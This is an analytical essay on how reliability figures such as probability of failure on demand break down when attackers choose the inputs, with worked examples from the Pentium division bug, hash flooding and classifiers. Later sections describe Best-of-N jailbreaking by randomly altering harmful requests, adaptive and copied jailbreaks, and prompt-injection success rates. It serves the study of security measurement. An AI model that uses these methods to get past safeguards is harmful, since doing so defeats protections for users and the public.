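# Adversarially chosen inputs and the random-demand model of software reliability

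## What a reliability figure assumes, and what an attacker changes

Software reliability is the probability that a program does what its users need, either over a period of running or on a single occasion. For systems that stand idle until something goes wrong, such as one that shuts down an overheating reactor, engineers measure single-occasion reliability by the probability of failure on demand, or pfd. A demand is an occasion when the system receives an input and must respond correctly. A pfd of 0.001 means that the system fails, on average, on one demand in a thousand.

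The usual model assumes that inputs arrive at random, some more often than others. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is an average over these inputs, and gives the chance that the software will get the next one wrong. This is a fair description of a reactor, where physical processes determine the inputs, but a poor one of a web server under attack, where a person chooses inputs to cause a failure. Even a program with an excellent pfd can fail on the first input an attacker sends.

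### Inputs, failures and profiles

Littlewood and Strigini (1997) describe the standard model in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for the European Space Agency's suppliers. Every input that the software could receive is a point in the input space. An input includes everything that affects the result, so a single point may represent a long sequence of sensor readings, together with their timing and the program's stored state. The failure region is the set of points on which the program does not produce acceptable output. The operational profile is a probability distribution over the input space that describes how likely each input is to occur in real use.

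Write F for the failure region and Q(x) for the probability that the profile gives to input x. Then the pfd is the total probability that the profile puts on the failure region:

pfd = sum of Q(x) over every x in F

The formula takes no account of how many inputs fail. A program can fail on a million inputs and still have a pfd near zero if its users hardly ever supply them, while a single failing input gives a pfd of at least a half if it makes up half of the traffic. Littlewood and Strigini therefore measure a fault by its "size", the probability of hitting the part of the failure region that a repair would remove. Sizes vary enormously, and they cite field data that Edward Adams published in 1984, in which about 30% of the faults would each have shown itself less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Spending money to find faults like those would barely improve reliability.

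A deterministic program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until somebody repairs the fault. Littlewood and Strigini explain in their 2000 survey, *Software Reliability and Dependability*, that such a program still needs probabilities because nobody knows which inputs will come next or where the remaining faults are. An attacker can remove both kinds of uncertainty.

### What a run of clean tests shows

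Suppose that testers draw n inputs at random from the operational profile, run them all and see no failure. If the true pfd is p, each test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large that probability is tiny, so a clean run is evidence against large values of p. To get a bound, rule out every p that would have given the clean run a chance of 5% or less:

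(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms turns this into n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the condition becomes approximately p ≥ 3/n. Those values are ruled out, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the pfd is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the logarithm is ln 0.01, about −4.6, and the bound is about 4.6/n.

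So demonstrating a pfd of 0.001 at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 random tests without a failure, and a pfd of 0.0001, which some nuclear protection systems must meet, takes 46,000. Testers can run that many, but they cannot test to the target for flight-control software in airliners, usually read as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, that would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 525,000 years. Any failure during testing also ends the failure-free run. The British nuclear industry treats a program that has been changed in any way, including by a repair, as a new program whose reliability must be demonstrated from scratch.

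Ladkin and Littlewood wrote *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015) largely to warn engineers who "put in the numbers" from their operating logs without checking whether the numbers apply. The numbers apply only if the testers notice every failure and each demand is independent of the ones before it, with a constant chance of failure. They also require the distribution of inputs in future use to be identical to the one in the record, not just similar.

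Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, doubt that real software often meets such conditions. One of their examples is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs and fails when the counter overflows. It runs correctly 65,535 times, which by the rule of three would put its pfd below 1 in 20,000, and then is certain to fail on the next run. Ladkin and Littlewood partly answer this by counting everything between one reset and the next as a single long input. The counter then becomes part of the input and the mathematics applies again, but the inputs are now so long that hardly any will ever recur. For an operating system, Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, concluded that nobody could plausibly show that the future distribution would match the past one, even with 100 million failure-free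 hours in the logs.

The profile has to be known and stay fixed, and inputs have to be chosen without regard to where the program fails. Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions only imply this last requirement, but one of their examples shows why it matters. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The operating history omits that combination because maintainers see no reason to log it. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces the combination, the software occasionally fails, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the historical ones. In a footnote, they add that a malicious insider who knows the combination could keep the software failing almost continually, but they treat this as a security question outside their scope.

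### The Pentium division fault

In 1994, a fault that involved no attacker started a public argument about how far a failure rate depends on the profile. Intel's Pentium processor divided by looking up successive digits of the quotient in a table of 2,048 entries, and five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. A division that used one of the five gave a slightly wrong result, usually beyond the sixth significant digit, and the chip gave no sign of the error. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, found the fault while computing with prime numbers. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the circuitry, reports that Intel replaced the chips at a cost of $475 million and that the designers had left out sixteen entries, eleven of them harmlessly.

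Before it gave in, Intel argued from a failure rate. Its white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994), assumed that every bit pattern was equally likely in both numbers of a division. Under that assumption, one division in 9 billion goes wrong. A spreadsheet user who does 1,000 divisions a day would wait nine million days for an error. Intel gave this as 27,000 years, though nine million days is closer to 24,600 years.

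IBM Research (1994) objected that real spreadsheets contain prices, not random bits. Subtracting 1.1 from 4.1 on a computer gives a number slightly below 3, which has a long run of ones in binary. Only divisors with such runs can reach the missing entries. From simulated sums in dollars and cents, IBM estimated that one divisor in 1,000 was at risk and that one numerator in 100,000 would then trigger the error, so one division in 100 million would go wrong. IBM also assumed that a user's machine did about 4,700 divisions a second for fifteen minutes a day, or 4.2 million a day, which gave one error every 24 days.

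The two waiting times differ by a factor of about 375,000. The change of profile accounts for a factor of 90, and the other 4,200 comes from assuming more divisions per day. That assumption is also less well supported. In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, a trade-journal analysis from that December, Gwennap pointed out that a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions each time it recalculates, and a division that came out right before will come out right again. He also thought IBM's error rate per division was too high, an "extreme upper bound", because it ignored how often people divide by whole numbers, which are safe. He noted that IBM sold processors in competition with Intel's.

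Other profiles change the error rate much more than IBM's did. Tim Coe, an engineer at another chip company, inferred from the wrong answers how the Pentium did division. He built a model that predicted most of the errors and used it to find far larger ones than Nicely had. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, reproduced the model and tried it on whole numbers below 100 after subtracting one millionth from each, which gives the sort of value that rounding produces. One in 400 of these divisions had a relative error of at least one part in a million.

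| Numbers in the division | Share of divisions that go wrong | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Random bit patterns | 1 in 9 billion | Sharangpani and Barton |
| Results of everyday decimal sums | 1 in 100 million | IBM Research |
| Divisors just under 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 | 1 in 200,000 | Coe, as Gwennap reports |
| Whole numbers under 100, less a millionth | 1 in 400 | Pratt |
| 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 | every one | Coe, as Pratt reports |

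Every row describes the same chip with the same five bad entries. There may be no good way to tell which row applied to an ordinary owner in 1994. Gwennap thought the true mix of operands nearly impossible to model, and Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, wrote that evaluating the risk to users "may very well be infeasible". The bottom row, though, does not depend on that mix. Coe found his numbers by studying failures and using them to find worse ones, and anybody who wanted a Pentium to give a wrong answer could have used the same numbers.

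### One failing input in four billion

A smaller example makes the attacker's advantage easy to compute. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, a paper on finding security bugs, describes a program that runs a certain piece of code only if a 32-bit input equals 10. A random input has one chance in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, of reaching that code. Suppose the code contains a fault, and the 10 is replaced with an arbitrary constant, because anybody counting up from zero would reach 10 on the eleventh try. The failure region is then a single point, and if the operational profile is uniform, the pfd is 1/2³², or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

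The average number of demands up to and including the first failure is 1/p, here 2³². If one random demand arrives each second, that takes about 136 years. Testers who run the program for a full year at that rate have a better than 99% chance of seeing no failures. From 31.6 million tests without a failure, they would conclude with 95% confidence that the pfd is below one in ten million. They would be correct, since the true pfd is about 400 times lower than that.

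An attacker who can read the code sees the constant and sends it. The first demand fails.

Suppose instead that the attacker cannot read the code, but each test leaks one bit of information. For example, the program might take slightly longer to reject numbers above the constant than numbers below it. The attacker tries the middle of the range, learns which half holds the constant, and repeats this on that half. Each test halves the candidates, so 32 tests are enough to find one value among 2³². At one test a second, this takes about half a minute.

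Neither the software nor its operational profile has changed, so its pfd is the same. Yet the chance of failure on the next demand has risen from one in 4.3 billion to certainty. In the formula, the attacker has replaced Q with a distribution that puts all its weight inside F. This is possible whenever F contains at least one input that the attacker can find and send, and the sum is then one. If F is empty, the sum is zero whatever anyone sends, so for an attacker with full knowledge the sum is always either zero or one.

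A run of successes also means something different when an attacker chooses the inputs. Under random demands the failure process is memoryless, so after a century without a failure the expected wait is still 136 years. But when an attacker halves the range with each test, at most two candidates remain after 31 tests without a failure, and one of the next two demands will fail. An operator who looked only at the log would see 31 correct responses and no cause for concern.

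Fault size also stops being a guide to what needs repair when an attacker chooses the inputs. Random testing finds faults in proportion to their size, which Littlewood and Strigini rightly consider an advantage for reliability, since the big faults are the ones users encounter. The faults in Adams's data that would surface once in 5,000 years hardly matter to those users. But an attacker who can find such a fault may use it as effectively as a large one, if the failure does damage the attacker wants. The small fault may even be more useful, because ordinary use is unlikely to expose it and prompt a repair.

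### Kinds of attacker

Measuring any of this requires a more specific description than "an attacker." The people in the example differ in what they know, what access they have and whether they adapt, and they need anywhere from one test to billions.

Knowledge made the largest difference, and it need not come from source code. Ladkin and Littlewood's insider only has to remember how to switch on the maintenance mode. Attackers may also know which inputs the assessors left out. Littlewood and Strigini observe that testers have to decide for themselves whether "illegal" values, such as the arcsine of 2, belong in the input space. Attackers can send these values either way. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite-navigation signals at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working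 as intended, which showed that the developer had missed an input.

Access covers how many inputs an attacker can submit, how quickly, and what comes back. An attacker who knows nothing about the constant and gets no hints can still try all 2³² values without repeating any. On average this takes half of 2³² tries, or 68 years at one a second, which is only twice as fast as submitting random inputs. With a private copy of the program and a machine that makes a million tries a second, the same attacker can finish the entire list in 72 minutes. Locking users out after ten bad inputs would stop this search on the live system but not on the private copy.

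An adaptive attacker chooses each input based on how the system responded to earlier ones, or on how its defences work. The half-minute search above is adaptive, unlike a list drawn up in advance. Adaptation departs furthest from the random-demand model, which requires each demand to be independent of what happened before. The three properties can partly substitute for one another. For example, an attacker with no inside knowledge can acquire it through patient querying, if the system allows enough queries and its responses reveal enough.

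Some attackers place a fault themselves instead of finding one. Daniels and Tudor mention hidden triggers that a malicious developer sets to go off under chosen conditions. Such software may run normally for years and build up a good record, because the developer picked conditions that the testers were unlikely to produce. The developer has chosen the fault to suit the profile, even though the profile does not depend on the fault.

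Machine learning models have failing inputs too. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make a model get it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help that its safeguards are meant to block.

People disagree about what should replace or supplement the pfd. Some keep the formula and treat the attacker as one more distribution of inputs, to be estimated like any other. Others stop counting demands and measure the effort needed for a breach, such as the time, money, skill or queries an attacker uses before succeeding. A third group accepts only a worst-case bound, a guarantee that holds for every input in a stated set, however the input is chosen. For machine-learning models, this kind of guarantee is called certified robustness. Sceptics think that any security figure implies more than anyone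 can know about people who have not attacked yet.

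## The view that an attacker is one more distribution of inputs

Anyone who wants to keep the pfd under attack can leave the formula alone and change the profile. Suppose that a share *a* of all demands comes from attackers, and that their inputs make the system fail with probability p_A. Then the chance that the next demand fails is

(1 − a) × (pfd in ordinary use) + a × p_A

If one demand in a million is hostile and hostile demands always succeed, they add about one in a million to the probability of failure on demand (pfd). This figure helps an operator decide how much to spend on protection, because expected losses depend on both how often attacks occur and whether they succeed. Treating attacks as a distribution of inputs also suits much hostile traffic, because automated scanners send the same known attacks to one machine after another. An operator can count these attacks in the logs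 like any other input.

Both numbers describe attackers, who will switch to whatever works. An operator whose logs show thousands of failed attacks has measured past attackers, and p_A changes as soon as someone has a working attack. To be useful against attackers, a probability has to depend as little as possible on what they will do.

### Changing the profile after the tests

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, asked how much worse a tested program can become when its use changes. He started with programs whose faults get repaired as soon as they show themselves. If a fault causes a failure on any one test with probability λ, then the chance that it stays hidden for T tests and causes a failure on the next one is

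λ(1 − λ)^T

Testers will almost certainly have found a large fault by then, and a tiny one hardly matters. The worst size lies in between, at λ = 1/(T + 1), where the expression is just under 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. So a single fault contributes less than 1/(eT) whatever its size, and N faults contribute less than N/(eT). For 12 faults and 10,000 tests, the bound is about 0.00044. Calculating it requires knowing roughly how many faults there are, but not how large they are. The bound holds only if the next demand comes from the same profile as the tests.

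For a new profile, Bishop counts how often each stretch of code runs. Call a stretch without branches a segment. Let L(j) be the number of lines in segment j, L the number in the whole program, and q(j) the number of times the segment runs per test. He assumes that every line is equally likely to contain a fault, and that a fault's failure rate rises in proportion to how often its segment runs. Moving from the test rates q to new rates q′ then multiplies the bound by

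S = sum over all segments of (L(j)/L) × (q′(j)/q(j))

Suppose a program has a main segment that always runs, followed by one of two branches, and each of the three segments is ten lines long. If testers send 99% of their tests down one branch and users later split evenly between the two, S is (1 + 0.505 + 50)/3, or about 17. Almost all of the increase comes from the branch that received 1% of the tests. If the testers split evenly and the users split 99 to 1, S is (1 + 1.98 + 0.02)/3, which is exactly 1.

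Bishop calls the even split a "fair" test profile. Under a fair profile, each branch gets tests in proportion to the amount of code it leads to. A later shift between branches then raises one term by as much as it lowers the others, so the bound stays the same however users divide their demands. Few real programs allow a fair profile. If a program first checks whether *a* is above 10 and then whether it is above 20, no choice of inputs can make the first condition true half the time and the second true 90% of the time. Loops of variable length and subroutines with several callers cause similar problems.

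A weaker result covers more programs. If each segment can run only a limited number of times per test, replacing q′(j) with those limits gives one multiplier that holds for every profile. For the small program tested 99 to 1, this multiplier is about 34, which slightly overstates the danger because no demand can take both branches.

Bishop tried the method on a program that determines when to shut down a reactor and has twelve known faults. After tests with inputs clustered around the middle of their ranges, the overall multiplier, which covers every profile, was 1,059, and the largest for any profile he compared was 346. After tests in which all input values were equally likely, these numbers were 6.6 and 1.2. When he switched between the two profiles, the measured failure rates stayed below the rescaled bounds. He could not compute an overall multiplier for a second program, which calls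 itself repeatedly, because there is no limit on how often its segments run.

Bishop's bound for every profile covers every way of spreading execution over the code, but not every way of choosing inputs, so an attacker can get around it. Bishop notes that a fault's failure rate can rise while its segment runs exactly as often as before, if more of the values that reach the segment trigger the fault. He has to assume that this does not happen, but an attacker makes it happen by choosing those values. Somebody who gave a Pentium the two numbers that Coe found would not make it divide more often than a spreadsheet user would, so the multiplier would be 1 even though every division failed.

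The earlier example of faulty code behind a single 32-bit value fits Bishop's assumptions better, because there the attacker does make the program run untested code. For a segment that no test has run, Bishop's bound is the expected number of faults in it multiplied by how often it now runs, regardless of the number of tests. If the program has ten faults and the hidden code makes up 1% of its lines, the bound is 0.1, however many random tests miss that code.

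### Weighting a classifier's failures by use

Execution rates are little help with an image classifier, which typically does the same arithmetic on every picture. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide up the inputs instead of the code. They measure the probability of misclassification per input, the equivalent of a pfd. They rely on the observation that, in collections of images, pictures of different things always differ by at least some minimum distance. If they cut the input space into cells smaller than that distance, all the pictures in a cell should have the same correct label.

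For each cell, the method estimates two numbers. A smooth density fitted to the collected data gives the probability that the next input lands in the cell. Running the classifier on random points from the cell gives the share of the cell that it gets wrong. The products add up to the figure for the whole classifier:

probability of misclassification = sum over all cells of (probability of the cell) × (share of the cell that fails)

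Zhao and colleagues label cells that contain no data by a vote among the classifier's predictions, which assumes that the classifier is usually right in those cells. If a cell contains data with two different labels, they count the whole cell as failing.

Their worked example is a square of points in two classes, cut into 250 × 250 cells. On average, 0.30% of a cell failed. Weighting each cell by how often its inputs occur raised the average to 0.49%, because the mistakes lay near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were most common. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, weighting lowered the figure from 10.7% to 3.7%. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, it barely changed the figure, from 23.8% to 23.4%. Ordinary test sets, which leave out the slightly altered pictures that the cells include, gave much lower error rates of 2.4% on MNIST and 8.5% on CIFAR10.

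The method improves on plain accuracy because it includes adversarial examples in the reliability figure, but it counts them as if they turned up by chance. It assumes that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, so a cell in which one point in a billion fails looks nearly perfect, even though an attacker looks for that point. Attackers also choose the cell, so weights estimated from ordinary data do not apply to them.

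Zhao and colleagues suggest that a formal proof could replace random sampling inside a cell, which would solve the first problem if anyone could check enough cells. Dividing the range of values for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image into just ten intervals would give 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. For the image datasets, they had to use compressed versions of the images and evaluate only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. They also left out the confidence bounds they had computed for the square.

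### Taking the choice away from the attacker

Another approach lets attackers send any input, but uses secret random numbers to determine which inputs are bad. The standard example is the hash table, which programs use to find stored items quickly. The program computes a number from each item's key, such as a name, and puts the item in the bucket with that number. With 10,000 keys spread evenly over 10,000 buckets, finding an item takes about one comparison. If all the keys land in one bucket, storing them takes about 50 million comparisons, because the program must compare each new key with every earlier one.

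Programmers had long accepted this worst case because ordinary keys almost never produce it. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, produced it on purpose. The hash functions in common use were public and simple, so an attacker could compute in advance thousands of keys that would share a bucket. Crosby and Wallach sent such keys to Bro, a program that watches networks for intruders, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem. After six minutes, Bro was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic.

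The remedy is to pick the hash function at random when the program starts and keep the choice secret. Designers take the function from a family in which any two different keys share a bucket with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of buckets. Since n keys form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs that collide is at most

n(n − 1)/(2m)

For 10,000 keys and 10,000 buckets, this is about 5,000, compared with 50 million under attack. The figure holds for any set of keys that the attacker chooses without knowing the secret. The table is again fast on average, but the average is now over possible values of the program's secret, which the defender controls, rather than over the inputs.

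This method works only if each input fails under a small share of the possible secrets. It doesn't help a program that crashes whenever a name is longer than 256 characters, because such a name causes a crash under every secret. The designer must also be able to scramble the input without changing the correct answer. Hash tables allow this because a lookup returns the same result whichever bucket the item is in.

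Some arithmetic offers the same freedom. Suppose a program multiplies its input by a fixed number, keeping only the remainder after division by N, and gets 0.1% of inputs wrong. A user who wants the answer for x can draw a secret random number r, run the program on x + r and on r, and subtract the second output from the first. Each of the two inputs is uniformly random on its own, whatever x is, so the result is wrong at most 0.2% of the time, even for an x that the program always gets wrong. *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993) develops methods of this kind for a range of functions.

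The secret must also stay hidden and keep attackers from predicting which keys collide. An attacker who can time the responses may be able to tell which keys collide. Aumasson and Bernstein, who published SipHash, a stronger keyed hash function, in 2012, found sets of keys that collide in the popular MurmurHash function whatever secret number it starts from.

A chatbot's designer has much less scope to use randomness as a defence. Scrambling a harmful request until the attacker no longer controls its meaning would also ruin honest users' questions. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to a picture before classifying it, gives some protection against small changes to images. Chatbots usually pick each word at random from a range of likely ones, but they draw afresh for every reply, so an attacker who gets a refusal can ask again.

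### Attack as repeated sampling

If each attempt succeeds with probability p regardless of what came before, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.0001, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 30,000.

By the rule of three, testers who make n attempts without a success can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. But if p is 3/n, an attacker who also makes n attempts has a 95% chance of getting through. To limit that attacker's chance to 1%, the testers would need to show that p is below about 0.01/n, which takes about 300n attempts without a success. A developer with millions of users cannot make 300 times as many attempts as those users can.

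The attempts also have to differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, observes that they can differ only through random variation in how the attacker phrases the request or randomness in the model or its defences. Without either, 10,000 attempts would all give the same result.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, used a crude method to produce the first kind of variation. Their program randomly scrambled letters, switched capitals and altered characters in a harmful request, such as one for instructions to make chlorine gas at home. If the model refused, the program tried another random version, up to 10,000 times. The researchers used 159 requests and checked apparent successes by hand. Their attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one version worked.

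On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, asking once in plain words worked for 0.6% of the requests. Random variations succeeded on 41% of them within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, the success rate at 10,000 attempts was 89%. On that model, 100 attempts were enough to succeed on half of the requests and cost $9. Repeating the plain request worked much less well than varying it, so the model's own randomness was only part of the cause.

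### Why many requests hold out for so long

Hughes and colleagues also noticed a regularity. As the number of attempts N grew, the success rate closely followed

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

with constants a and b that depended on the model. When the success rate is close to one, the left side is nearly the same as the share of requests that still hold out. That share follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. Using results from 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted the rates at up to 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

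Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this power law is odd, because the chance that all k attempts at a single request fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, faster than a power law. They checked the data for each request and found the exponential decline. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because p differs between them.

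Suppose that each attempt at any request succeeds with probability p = 0.5. After ten attempts, 0.1% of requests have not yet succeeded, and after 100 practically none are left. Now suppose that p varies between requests and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so that the first attempt still works half the time on average. The share of requests left after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over all values of p, which is 1/(k + 1). That share is 9% after ten attempts and about 1% after 100, because requests with a high p tend to succeed early and those left mostly have a low p.

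The Beta distribution makes this more general. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), so a smaller α means that more requests have a p close to zero. To find the average of (1 − p)^k, multiply the density by (1 − p)^k and integrate. The multiplication merely replaces β with β + k, so the result is a ratio of two standard integrals:

share holding out = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k)]

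Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large k, the second bracket is very close to k^(−α). The first does not depend on k, so call it C:

share holding out ≈ C × k^(−α)

This is a power law with exponent α. When α and β are both 1, the share is 1/(k + 1), as in the simple case.

The result also makes sense without the algebra. After k attempts, the attacker has succeeded on nearly all requests with p well above 1/k and on few with p well below it. The share of requests not yet broken is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/k, which for a Beta distribution shrinks like k^(−α). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1), so only the distribution's shape near zero affects the exponent.

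For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the fitted exponent was 0.31, so ten times as many attempts roughly halve the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded. For GPT-4o mini it was 0.49, and the share falls to about a third. The small open model Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the permitted attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the overall decline. The attempts were not strictly independent, because Hughes and colleagues stopped working on a request after the first success and sent attempts in batches of 60. Schaeffer and colleagues concede this in an appendix, though they think it makes little difference.

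The slow average does not protect against an attacker who wants one particular thing. That attacker faces a single value of p and needs about 1/p attempts on average, whether or not other requests are harder.

### How well the forecasts hold

If the distribution of p determines how the success rate grows with more attempts, testers can estimate that distribution from a few attempts per request and calculate the rate for many more. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, showed that this works better than fitting a straight line to the early success rates, which are not independent because they are all computed from the same attempts. They fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each request and make more of their attempts on the hardest requests, since those determine the success rate after many attempts.

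Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used a similar fit to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts from data on 100 attempts. They give the average error as 1.66 percentage points in one place and 1.25 in another, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that comparing attacks on a single attempt can rank them in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random alterations did worse than a more sophisticated attack on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

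Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the power law is exact. In his model, the values of p thin out near zero faster than a Beta distribution allows, and the exponent slowly rises with the number of attempts. If he is right, a fixed power law will underestimate the success of attackers who make very many attempts. His model predicted results at 10,000 attempts using data from at most 100 attempts, but he tested it only on fairly small open models.

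All of these forecasts concern a fixed list of requests, but a developer also has to worry about queries that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, forecast how dangerous the worst of a large number of future queries would be. For each test query they measured the probability p of a harmful answer, which was often tiny but above zero. They then used only the ten highest values, which in a test of 1,000 queries show how the probability rises between the top 1% of queries and the top 0.1%. Extreme value theory suggests that −log(−log p), plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, should approach a straight line. Extending the line gives the value to expect for the worst of 100,000 queries.

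They tried this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, deployment sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. Most of those errors probably concerned very small probabilities, since the absolute error averaged less than 0.02. The forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than too high, 34% of the time.

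Some developers now publish success rates by number of attempts. In February 2026 Anthropic did so for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The rate of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. So either some cases were much harder than others, as Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation has it, or the attempts were not independent.

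In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times. On its own, this shows only that p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, is below about 1.5%. If p were 1.5%, another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Later models have done better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan. For the related model Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, gives an attack success rate of 0.41% in coding tests with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The meaning of such a rate depends heavily on whether it counts scenarios or attempts. If attacks succeed in 0.41% of scenarios within 200 attempts, the model is hard to break. If 0.41% of independent attempts succeed and every scenario is equally hard, an attacker who makes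 200 attempts at a scenario has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Attackers who learn

The calculations for repeated attempts explicitly assume that the attacker learns nothing from a refusal. Kazdan and colleagues exclude jailbreaks that adapt to earlier replies. Biroli excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to "non-adaptive adversaries" and assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

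Real attackers can read the replies. A refusal may reveal which word caused it, and the next attempt can leave that word out. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of success at each attempt, given that all earlier ones failed, then the chance that k attempts all fail is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k)

Suppose that p starts at 0.0001 and that the attacker learns enough from each refusal to raise p by 1% of its current value. This attacker reaches a 63% chance of success after about 464 attempts, rather than the 10,000 needed without learning. Testers would get little warning from early results, because over the first 100 attempts this attacker has a 1.7% chance of success, compared with 1.0% for one who never learns. If they assumed independent attempts at the starting rate, they would forecast a 4.5% chance of success after 464 attempts.

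Attackers can also learn from one another. Hughes and colleagues found that a randomly altered prompt that had worked once worked again about 20% of the time. Someone who copies it starts with p near 0.2 and has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten tries. When the researchers combined their random changes with a known technique that fills the start of the prompt with examples of a model complying, they needed 274 attempts instead of 6,000 to succeed on 74% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was the same in both cases, so p depends on the method of attack as much as on the model. An attacker can also raise p before the first attempt by studying a published defence.

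Learning could also be modelled as a random process. A demand would then be a whole campaign, from an attacker's first query to the last, much as Ladkin and Littlewood treated everything between two resets of a counter as one long input. The pfd would be the chance that a campaign succeeds, and the formula would apply again. But to estimate it, testers would need many independent campaigns by the kinds of people who will attack the system, and each campaign takes days or weeks of skilled work, whereas a random test takes a second. The campaigns would also soon stop being independent, because other attackers copy what works and defenders repair what failed.

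## The view that security can be measured by attacker effort, and the case against it

Running thousands of campaigns by skilled attackers and counting the successes would cost too much, but security can instead be measured by the effort a campaign takes. For example, Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, gives a TL-30 rating to safes that experts with ordinary tools could not open in 30 minutes of work. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed a similar measure for computers in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993).

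At the time, the US Department of Defense used the Orange Book to grade computer systems by the safeguards their designers had put in. A higher grade probably meant fewer break-ins, but nobody could work out from the grade how many to expect. Littlewood and colleagues wanted figures for security like those reliability engineers already had, such as the average effort before the next breach or the chance of withstanding an attack of a given size.

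### Why effort and not time

Reliability engineers count time or demands until a failure, but neither count is of much use for describing attacks. Even a weak system can run for decades without a breach if nobody attacks it. An attacker can spend weeks practising on another copy of the system, and the owner's count won't include that time. Whether a bribe works depends on its size, not its duration. Someone who plants a Trojan horse, a harmful function hidden inside ordinary software, does almost all of the work before the system goes into service.

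Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with effort, which is meant to combine money, hours, skill and experience. Let E be the effort that attackers spend before the next breach, treated as a random variable. The security function is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e:

R(e) = P(E > e)

If R(100 hours) is 0.9, an attacker who is willing to spend 100 hours fails nine times in ten. The function starts at one and can only fall. The hazard rate describes how fast it falls at each point, for an attacker who has not succeeded so far:

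h(e) = f(e)/R(e)

Here f is the probability density of E. If an attacker has spent effort e without success, the probability that a little more effort will succeed is about h(e) times the extra effort. Integrating the hazard h from zero to e gives H(e), and R(e) = exp(−H(e)).

The simplest case is a constant hazard λ, which gives the exponential distribution, R(e) = exp(−λe). This is the random-demand model with small units of effort in place of demands, and it is also memoryless. If the mean effort to breach is 50 hours, λ is 0.02 per hour and the system withstands 100 hours of attack with probability e⁻², or about 14%.

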